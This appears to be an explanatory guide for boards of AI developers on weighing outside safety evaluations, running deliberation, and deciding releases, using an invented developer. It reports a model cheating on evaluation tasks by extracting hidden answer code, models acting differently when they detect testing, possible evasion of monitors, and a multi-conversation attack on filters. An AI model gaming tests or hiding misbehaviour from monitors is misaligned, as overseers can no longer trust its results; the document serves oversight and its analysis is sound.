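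Publication is usually the most disputed term. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Directors don't need to wait for publication, since they can demand the full text. They should still want as much of it published as possible, because outside specialists may notice a flaw that a lay board would miss.

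The safety committee should receive the first draft of the assessment when management does, so that it can see later what changed. It should also ask the assessor to list everything it requested but didn't get. Directors of a company that only uses AI can rarely negotiate these terms with the developer, but they can ask which version the assessor tested, who paid, and whether the tests resembled the work they want the model to do. For example, good results on weapons tests are of little use to a bank that plans to let a model read customers' letters.

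### How much a clean result should reassure a board

Suppose that 20% of models like Norvane's are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the test catches 140 of them and misses 60. It also clears 760 of the 800 safe models. So 820 models get a clean result, and 60 of those, or 7.3%, are dangerous.

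| What the board has | Dangerous models left | All models left | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| One clean result | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |
| A second clean result from an independent test | 18 | 740 | 2.4% |
| A second clean result from a test that always agrees with the first | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |

The independent second test catches 70% of the 60 dangerous models that remain, which leaves 18. A test that shares every blind spot with the first catches none of them, even if a respected firm runs it. Most real pairs of tests fall between these extremes. Two tests that use the same list of harmful questions are close to the second extreme, so the second firm should use a different method, such as human experts instead of automated prompts.

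A flagged result is more informative. Of the 180 models that the first test flags, 140 (78%) are dangerous. If management responds to a flag by ordering another test, the directors should ask management what was wrong with the first test.

Boards also need to know about every test management commissioned. If management quietly hires three independent firms and shows the board one clean report, the effect is the same as picking the most favourable of several scoring methods. When each firm has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous model, at least one of the three will pass it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 14%, nearly twice what the board would conclude if it thought only one firm had been hired. A rule that the committee receives every outside assessment, including unfinished ones, prevents this.

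Nobody knows the true figures for a frontier model, so a board shouldn't quote 7.3% as if it described one. The calculation is still useful because it shows what to ask the assessor: if this model were dangerous, how likely would your test be to reveal it, and how do you know? An assessor who has found planted flaws in other models has some basis for an answer.

### Three measurements of one model

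METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

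METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

A management summary could have given the board the "11 hours" figure alone and been accurate. Directors can protect themselves by asking which scoring choices would change the conclusion, and by how much. METR did conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but this independent judgement relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress.

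Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showing that awareness of testing and oversight affects how models behave. If this awareness cut the share of dangerous models that Norvane's test catches from 70% to 30%, a clean result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 15.6%.

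METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour because OpenAI's staff had noticed it and told METR about it. METR would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. When safety figures improve suddenly, even a board that expects them to improve each year should therefore ask whether the developer changed the model's behaviour or only trained it not to show the signs that monitors look for.

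Even honest results may not hold outside the laboratory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The White House accord later that month also called for outside assessors.

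Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that an open letter from evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

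METR followed on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model design. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what it had to remove. Newer partners get weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

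These terms came out of a dispute. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after Amodei, and then OpenAI, had publicly supported editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who works at two laboratories could carry secrets from one to the other.

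OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

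In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* supports this criticism. It reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects. Apollo can't publish what those employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how the restrictions limited its work. Directors who read Apollo's reports should probably start with any such explanation.

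METR's November report on Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR studied internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The project began before the embedding pledge. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's directors can read the removed passages, so they have less excuse than the public if they don't ask what is causing the acceleration.

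*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) compares the plan with bank supervision and argues that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it would check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. A board could supply a little of the missing authority by requiring the safety committee's consent before management restricts or ends an evaluator's access.

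### Audit laws and a young profession

So far, companies have given outside evaluators access voluntarily. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers from 2028, which gives boards about a year to find out what an auditor would need to see. California's auditor registry may help them find candidates. But Gujarat also had a list of certified auditors, and many of them filed false pollution readings while the factories they audited chose and paid them.

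Some experts think the field is too young for boards to rely heavily on its findings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. A weak audit could do harm if it reassured directors who would otherwise have delayed a release. There may also be too few competent people to do the work the companies have promised, and a large contract could tempt a consultancy to start before it has the skills.

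This objection is strong against treating a clean evaluation as proof of safety, but much weaker against auditing controls. An auditor can already check whether staff ran the required tests, whether the monitoring covers every internal use of a model and whether anyone removed an unfavourable result. These checks don't have to wait for a science of evaluation. Neither does reforming who chooses and pays the assessor, since Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they had reliable instruments.

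Financial auditing also began before its methods were good. From the 1930s, American law required many companies to publish audited accounts. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets, including inventory in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. Auditors then made it standard practice to watch companies count their inventory. Auditors of frontier AI will probably learn from failures too, but some of those failures could be far worse than false accounts. Until their methods improve, a board has good reason to begin with audits of controls, and to treat a clean evaluation as one piece of evidence for a release.

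## Running the board's discussion

Discussion among directors can bring out a fact that only one of them knows, which averaging their separate estimates can't do. It can also make them agree more and feel surer without making them more accurate. Directors can guard against much of this by each writing down a private estimate, discussing their reasons as a group, and then each estimating again. Most of the evidence for this procedure comes from students and volunteers answering questions with known answers, so a board deciding whether to release a model should apply it with some caution.

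### Four facts that nobody combines

Norvane, the invented developer, wants to release another model above its weapons threshold. Management's paper gives every director the same three reassuring facts. An outside team spent six weeks trying to get the weapons-planning task past the filters and failed, Norvane's engineers repeated part of that test and got the same result, and a rival has sold a similar model for four months without any known misuse. Four directors also each know something that isn't in the paper.

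| Director | What only this director knows | Why it sounds harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A newly published attack splits a forbidden request across several conversations | Norvane's current models forget each conversation when it ends |
| Auditor | The filters read one conversation at a time | They always have |
| Retailer | The new model will remember earlier conversations | Customers asked for it |
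| Lawyer | The outside team finished before engineers added the memory | The team had completed its contract |

Together, the four facts mean that the attack may work on launch day and that nobody has tested it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, where members can find the best answer only by combining facts that each holds alone. All four directors arrive in favour of release, so a vote or an average of their views would confirm their mistake.

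Discussion could bring out facts that only one director knows, but it often doesn't. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) points out that the more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. Suppose each of Norvane's four directors has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know comes up 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), while a fact that only one knows comes up half the time. If each director knows one fact that the others don't, all four of those facts come up in only 6% of meetings. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

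Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and the other two had four each. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read only two of the best candidate's good qualities but all four of his bad ones, though the group together still had all eight good ones. The best candidate was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups with full information but only 18% of the 38 groups with split information, even though the researchers had warned the students that others might know things they didn't. After the discussion, students in the split groups remembered more good points about the candidate their group chose than they had before, and little of what could have been said against him.

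In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They found that only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

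A chair can therefore ask each director in turn, before anyone gives an opinion, what they know that isn't in the board papers. If that raises the chance of hearing each private fact to 90%, all four facts come up 66% of the time. But experiments that separated sharing facts from weighing them suggest that almost half of groups would miss the best answer even if every fact came out, because people discount facts that count against their first preference. So it's better to collect facts before directors have argued for a position in front of colleagues.

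### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Experiments on numerical estimates seem to conflict on whether social influence helps. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12 (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The students estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times for each question, and earned money for close answers. Between rounds, they saw the other students' estimates for some questions, only the average for others, and nothing for the rest. Seeing other estimates made the students more confident and drew their answers together, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate.

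Lorenz and colleagues were only partly right to conclude that social influence undermines the wisdom of groups. By the identity for averages given earlier, if estimates draw together and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Simon Farrell confirmed later in 2011 that this had happened in the Zurich data. But social influence does harm anyone who treats the agreement as evidence. The students' estimates covered a narrower range, with the true answer closer to its edge, so someone relying on that range would have been more confident and more often misled.

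These students also never exchanged reasons. Neither did the 1,360 people recruited online for *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), who guessed things like the number of sweets in a jar. Most of them were in networks of 40, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised their own answer twice. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%. People whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more, which moved the average closer to the truth.

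In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. These groups did not reliably improve. They became more accurate if the central person's first estimate pulled them towards the truth, and less accurate if it pulled them away. Even the gain in the equal networks may not be dependable, because in Becker's later experiment on financial forecasts, individuals improved but the group average did not.

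*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people at a public event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to discuss and agree on an answer to half of the questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates.

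This result is less useful to a single board than it first appears. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of its own five members' first estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten people's first estimates. Discussion reduced the error that people shared, but it pushed different groups in different directions. In an invented example, individuals guess 30 units too low on average, with a typical scatter of 33 around that average. Groups guess only 15 units too low on average, but their answers scatter by 30.

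| Whose answers are averaged | Shared error | Scatter left after averaging | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five individuals | 30 | 14.8 | 33.4 |
| One group of five | 15 | 30 | 33.5 |
| 1,400 individuals | 30 | 0.9 | 30.0 |
| Four groups of five | 15 | 15 | 21.2 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared scatter and the squared shared error. Averaging more individuals' estimates removes the scatter but leaves the shared error, whereas four separate discussions reduce both. A developer could imitate this by having its safety committee, its outside advisers and the nonprofit or trust above the board each reach a conclusion before the three groups compare their conclusions. However, if all three groups discuss the same slides, any error in the slides will remain.

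### Dominant voices and extreme estimates

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, did much to reconcile these experiments. They reanalysed data on 2,885 people from four studies, including the Zurich one and Becker's. Whether influence helped depended on the combination of how much a few people dominated and how the first estimates were distributed.

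If the estimates lie fairly evenly around their average, a dominant person mainly adds their own error to the result. But when most people guess low and a few guess far too high, the extreme guesses distort a plain average. A dominant person picked at random will probably have made an ordinary guess, which pulls the group back towards a sensible answer. Almaatouq and colleagues found no support for the idea that equal influence is always best.

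A board has less reason than these groups to expect a dominant member to help, because the person who dominates a board isn't picked at random. A chair or chief executive may have a stake in the launch or have heard only management's side.

The spread of the estimates also matters, because one very high estimate can pull the average far above the median. In Zurich the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, the median was 170, and the true figure was 198. Directors' probabilities can't exceed 100%, but they may still differ enormously for a rare danger. If five directors say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 1% but the average is 6.7%, almost entirely because of one person. A board should agree beforehand whether its rules refer to the average or the median, and show both. A large gap between them is a reason to find out why one director said 30%. That director may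 have misread the question, or may be the only one who has read the test log.

### Polarisation and groupthink

Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In a 2007 study, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

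Political opinions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the people who changed their views moved away from the truth. Stasser and Titus describe one explanation for the shift, which is that members who lean the same way know different arguments for their side and hear new ones from each other. If so, they are responding to real but one-sided information. Directors who become more certain after a discussion can ask which new fact made them more certain. If nobody can name one, they have probably just heard the same argument several times.

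Reassurance can spread in a similar way. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020), 2,480 people in 108 groups had to decide whether to "evacuate" from a danger that might not exist. People who could communicate made fewer necessary evacuations than isolated people, because false reassurance spread among them. They also made fewer unnecessary ones, so avoiding discussion isn't a solution. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports a related experiment with repeated rounds. By the fourth round, 77% of choices were correct in networks whose connections could change, compared with 59% among isolated people. Those participants had several chances to learn from their mistakes, but a board that decides on a few releases a year has little chance to do so.

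Many directors know these dangers as groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in 1972 to explain disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Janis argued that close-knit groups under pressure suppress doubts to preserve their unity. The evidence for the theory is much weaker than its fame suggests. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in 1993 that most of its support came from looking back at fiascos without comparing them with decisions that turned out well, which would have missed any close-knit group that suppressed doubts and still succeeded.

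Experiments have given little support to the claim that unity is the problem. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when members had different clues. Directors who know each other well may therefore be better at bringing out information that only some of them hold, provided they feel free to disagree.

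*New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), a university press release about Becker's experiment, also goes too far, in the opposite direction. The experiment showed strangers the average of one another's guesses, which tells us little about colleagues who have to face the chief executive again next month.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Collecting private estimates before discussion brings the most benefit for the effort. It takes a few minutes and preserves the directors' separate judgements, which the Zurich experiment suggests can disappear after a single look at other people's numbers. The chair also learns who disagrees, and if a director later changes position, the board can ask why.

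The evidence for having the chair speak last is less direct. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some group leaders to encourage discussion and others to state their own solution early. Groups with encouraging leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were close-knit made no difference. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) identifies the concentration of influence as the key property of a network for the accuracy of its average judgement. Neither result comes from a study of boards, but the chair loses very little by waiting to speak.

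Findings on dissent conflict. Stasser and Titus expected that groups divided between two inferior candidates would discuss the facts more thoroughly and discover the best one, but they did not. Disagreement did help in a 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had started with the right answer, and better still when one had. The earlier comparison involved only 38 groups and could easily have missed such an effect, so the later result deserves more weight. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) argues that groups outperform their members when they discuss and process information more intensely and with less bias.

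If nobody disagrees, a chair can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal friction. It adds that the benefit may shrink when the best answer is more deeply hidden. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues also found that a procedure based on advocacy brought out more information than open discussion. But in experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a sincere objector thought of more and better solutions than people who faced someone playing a role. A board should therefore ask the director with the most unusual private estimate to speak before it appoints a devil's advocate.

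In a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, everyone imagines that the plan has already failed and writes down why, so the board doesn't need a dissenter. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people reviewed a plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other methods of criticism did. That doesn't necessarily mean it made their judgement more accurate, since lower confidence is an improvement only in people who were too confident. A ten-minute premortem is still worthwhile for a board whose private estimates all fall between 1% and 3%.

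Two methods combine several of these steps. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and estimate again. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate estimates, two in which it was less accurate and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Written rounds suit a committee that has a week, but they are less suitable when directors need to question each other. Almaatouq and colleagues note that open discussion sometimes outperforms exchanging numerical estimates.

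In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), members make private estimates, discuss them live, and then privately estimate again. They don't have to agree. For each quantity, they usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which makes them consider both directions. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the feedback and second round improved both. Of all these methods, IDEA probably fits a safety committee best, because members can question each other without the first speaker setting everyone's estimate.

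### One release meeting, run in two ways

Norvane's safety committee consists of the four directors from the earlier example and a chair who is a physician. The committee is estimating the chance that someone outside Norvane gets the weapons-planning task past the filters within 90 days of release. The directors have already agreed to accept a six-week delay to avoid a 5% chance of this, and to apply the 5% limit to the average of their estimates. All the figures are invented.

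The papers arrive on Monday, with six pages from management arguing for release and six from the safety lead arguing for more testing. By Wednesday evening each director sends the committee's secretary a probability, a reason, and any relevant fact missing from the papers. No director sees another's answers. The estimates range from 2% to 15%, with an average of 6% and a median of 4%.

On Thursday the secretary begins by reading out the five numbers and the four missing facts, without saying who gave them. The engineer, who gave the highest estimate, then explains that she has seen no test of an attack that spreads a request over several conversations. The retailer, who gave the lowest, trusts the outside team's six weeks of work. The lawyer points out that the team never saw the memory feature. The auditor asks whether the filters will read what the model remembers, and the chair calls the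 head of testing, who says they won't.

After 40 minutes of discussion, the directors write down their second estimates. The last column of the table shows the same meeting run badly. Nobody collects the missing facts, and the chair opens by saying, "I'm comfortable with this, but I'd like to hear from everyone." The directors then give their second estimates aloud, starting with the chair.

| Director | Private first estimate | Second estimate, good meeting | Second estimate, bad meeting |
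|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15% | 35% | 6% |
| Chair | 6% | 20% | 3% |
| Auditor | 4% | 25% | 3% |
| Lawyer | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Retailer | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| **Average** | **6%** | **21.8%** | **3.4%** |
| **Median** | **4%** | **25%** | **3%** |

In the good meeting, the directors' estimates end further apart than they began, and the final average is higher than any of the first estimates. The minutes can record why the directors changed their minds: the filters don't read the model's memory, and the outside team never tested that memory. A specialist could check both claims the same afternoon. Someone who saw only the estimates would think the discussion had polarised the board.

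The retailer still disagrees, so the minutes record her estimate and quote her reason: "The memory is off unless a customer turns it on, and I expect few will." They also record that she would change her mind if she saw evidence that more than one customer in twenty would use it. The board can later check her prediction, and her reason shows the other four an assumption they may have neglected.

In the bad meeting, the average estimate falls below the 5% limit and the directors leave more united. Several signs show that something went wrong. The range has shrunk from 13 percentage points to four, although nobody has introduced a new fact. Three directors have ended on the first figure spoken. The engineer has cut her estimate by more than half without giving a reason. Someone who knew nothing about AI could see all of this from the minutes and the two sets of numbers, so a committee could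 ask its secretary to check for such signs before it votes.

A good procedure can still produce a wrong answer. If the lawyer had missed the date of the outside test, or all five directors had misunderstood how the filters work, the second estimates would have been wrong too. When the papers leave a gap that no director can fill, the committee's own staff or an outside assessor should fill it.

### AI tools in the discussion

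A director may now ask a language model to summarise the papers, suggest questions or argue the other side. A 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gives some support to the last use. Groups made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation while a language model played devil's advocate. The results suggested that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against it. A language model could also give a committee an objection when no director has one, but the objection can't be sincere in Nemeth's sense because the model is playing a role.

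Using a model as an extra judge looks less promising. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied small panels of judges, some with three or four people and others mixing people with AI. It reports that debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker models do so. Stronger models may do better, but a committee would need evidence about the particular model before giving its opinion any weight.

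When one model simulates a board by playing seven directors with different backgrounds, the characters may also use different vocabularies and still make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the seven count as about 1.2 independent judges, by the formula given earlier. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Unanimity in a simulated board is therefore very weak evidence that its conclusion is right, but the exercise can still be useful as a rehearsal, since it may raise a question that management should answer before the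 real meeting.

A board can be more likely to miss a serious flaw when every director relies on the same AI summary, even if the summary is more reliable than any one director. Suppose the flaw is on page 140 of the board papers, and each of five directors reading alone has a 40% chance of missing it. If they miss it independently, all five will do so only 1% of the time. If they all read only an AI summary that omits the flaw 20% of the time, the whole board will miss it 20% of the time. If two of the five read the original papers instead, the figure falls to about 3%.

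At a frontier developer, the most convenient AI tool for summarising board papers is likely to be the company's own model, which may be the one awaiting approval or closely related to it. Directors would then be using a model to summarise the evidence about its own safety, including evidence that it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A committee can reduce these risks by using another company's model, having at least two directors read the original papers without AI, and collecting all the directors' private estimates before anyone opens the summary.

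## Deciding to release, delay or stop, and making the decision hold

Once directors have estimated a danger, they must decide how long a delay it justifies, how many of them must agree to impose it, and what to do if the chief executive resists. If the company could repair the harm, they can compare what would be lost by waiting with the harm that waiting would probably prevent. If nobody could undo the harm, it is safer for them to follow a limit they agreed on beforehand. The board must also be able to make its decision last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest legal power when it dismissed the chief executive, but four days later it agreed to take him back.

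### Comparing a delay with the harm it avoids

The safety committee at Norvane, the invented developer, ended its well-run meeting with an average estimate of 21.8%. Suppose a six-week delay would cost the company and its customers $40 million, and the harm if someone got the weapons-planning task past the filters would average $800 million, mostly to outsiders. The delay is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of this happening by at least 5 percentage points (40 ÷ 800), which is the limit the directors had agreed.

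More testing would remove only part of the risk. If the engineers have a 70% chance of finding and closing the gap in six weeks, the delay lowers the risk by 15.3 percentage points. That reduction is worth $122 million, about three times the cost of the delay. With the 3.4% average from the badly run meeting, the same calculation gives only $19 million, so the committee would have released the model.

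The finance chief can probably state the cost of a delay to the nearest million, while any estimate of the harm from a release is a rough guess. Directors may give the cost too much weight just because it is more precise. They should also count the harm to outsiders from either choice, since a delay can hurt people who would have benefited from the model.

### Where the comparison fails

A board can end a delay at any time but can't always reverse a release. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and would earn Norvane $100 million if it is safe. Six weeks of tests would cost $10 million and show for certain whether it is safe. The table gives the average result of each choice, in millions of dollars.

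| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, and switch the model off if it proves dangerous, at a loss of 30 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 | 74 |
| Release now in a form that anyone can download and keep, with a loss of 300 if it is dangerous | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Test first, then release only if it is safe | 0.8 × 100 − 10 | 70 |

Releasing now is slightly better than waiting if Norvane can withdraw the model. If it can't, waiting is much better, even though releasing now still looks profitable on average. An irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on what one learns later, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 about building on wilderness.

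This calculation still puts a price on the harm, which is unreliable for a catastrophe. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of causing one justifies spending $10 million on a delay, and a one-in-10,000 chance justifies $1 billion. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the sceptics' and worried experts' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100 after eight weeks of discussion, so a board could justify almost any decision by choosing which expert to rely on.

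Judging releases by their average outcome also makes most sense when gains from good releases can make up for losses from bad ones. If each release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company has only a 37% chance of making 100 releases without one, and profits from the other releases could not compensate the people killed. For such harms, the board should set a ceiling on the risk it will accept and refuse to raise it to gain revenue. The ceiling must be above zero, or the company could release nothing.

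### How many directors should be able to stop a release

A board that decides by simple majority treats a needless delay and a dangerous release as equally bad mistakes. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and each of five directors, independently of the others, objects to 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

| Votes needed to stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Share of stopped models that are dangerous |
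|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 6% | 57% |
| Two | 91% | 26% | 28% |
| One | 99% | 67% | 14% |

For the middle row, if the model is dangerous, the chance that no director objects is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, and the chance that exactly one objects is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 7.7%. The chance that at least two object is therefore 91.3%.

The best rule depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a needless stop. Out of 1,000 models, requiring two votes to stop a release instead of three stops another 23 dangerous models and 184 safe ones, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than eight times as bad as a needless stop. Requiring one vote instead of two stops fewer than eight additional dangerous models and 369 additional safe ones, which is worthwhile only if a dangerous release is more than 48 times as bad. At Norvane the ratio is 20 (800 ÷ 40), so two votes should be enough to stop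 a release.

Under that rule, almost three in four stops would turn out to be unnecessary. The committee should tell staff this before adopting the rule, or staff will soon conclude that the directors panic easily.

The figures also assume that the directors' errors are independent. If all five always reacted alike, changing the number of votes would achieve nothing.

A one-vote rule may also catch less than the table suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring juries to be unanimous can lead them to convict more innocent people. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, so a juror with doubts may decide the others know better. A director who can block a release alone may reason the same way and keep quiet. Norvane could make objecting easier by letting any two directors impose one six-week delay and requiring three votes to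 extend it.

### Releasing in stages and attaching conditions

Directors can approve a partial release instead of a full one or none. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for hacking ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company at first limited the model to defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, and blocked it from writing attack code. OpenAI planned to give trusted users in its Daybreak programme access to more complex work later.

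A first stage with few users can easily miss a rare danger. If one user in 10,000 would misuse the model successfully, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including one. Vetting users makes the trial safer but less informative, because it excludes the people most likely to misuse the model.

Staged release also does nothing about risks inside the company. For those, OpenAI needed the controls described earlier on its own work with Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, while it made its research environments more secure.

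A conditional approval works only if someone reliably checks that its conditions are met. Norvane's committee might allow a release to 200 vetted customers with the memory feature switched off. The committee could allow memory to be turned on once the filters scan what it stores and an outside team has failed 300 times to get past them. The approval should name the person who will confirm that both conditions are met, and it should lapse after 60 days unless the committee votes to renew it. Otherwise a temporary permission can become permanent because nobody puts it back on the agenda.

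### How OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three of its members worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

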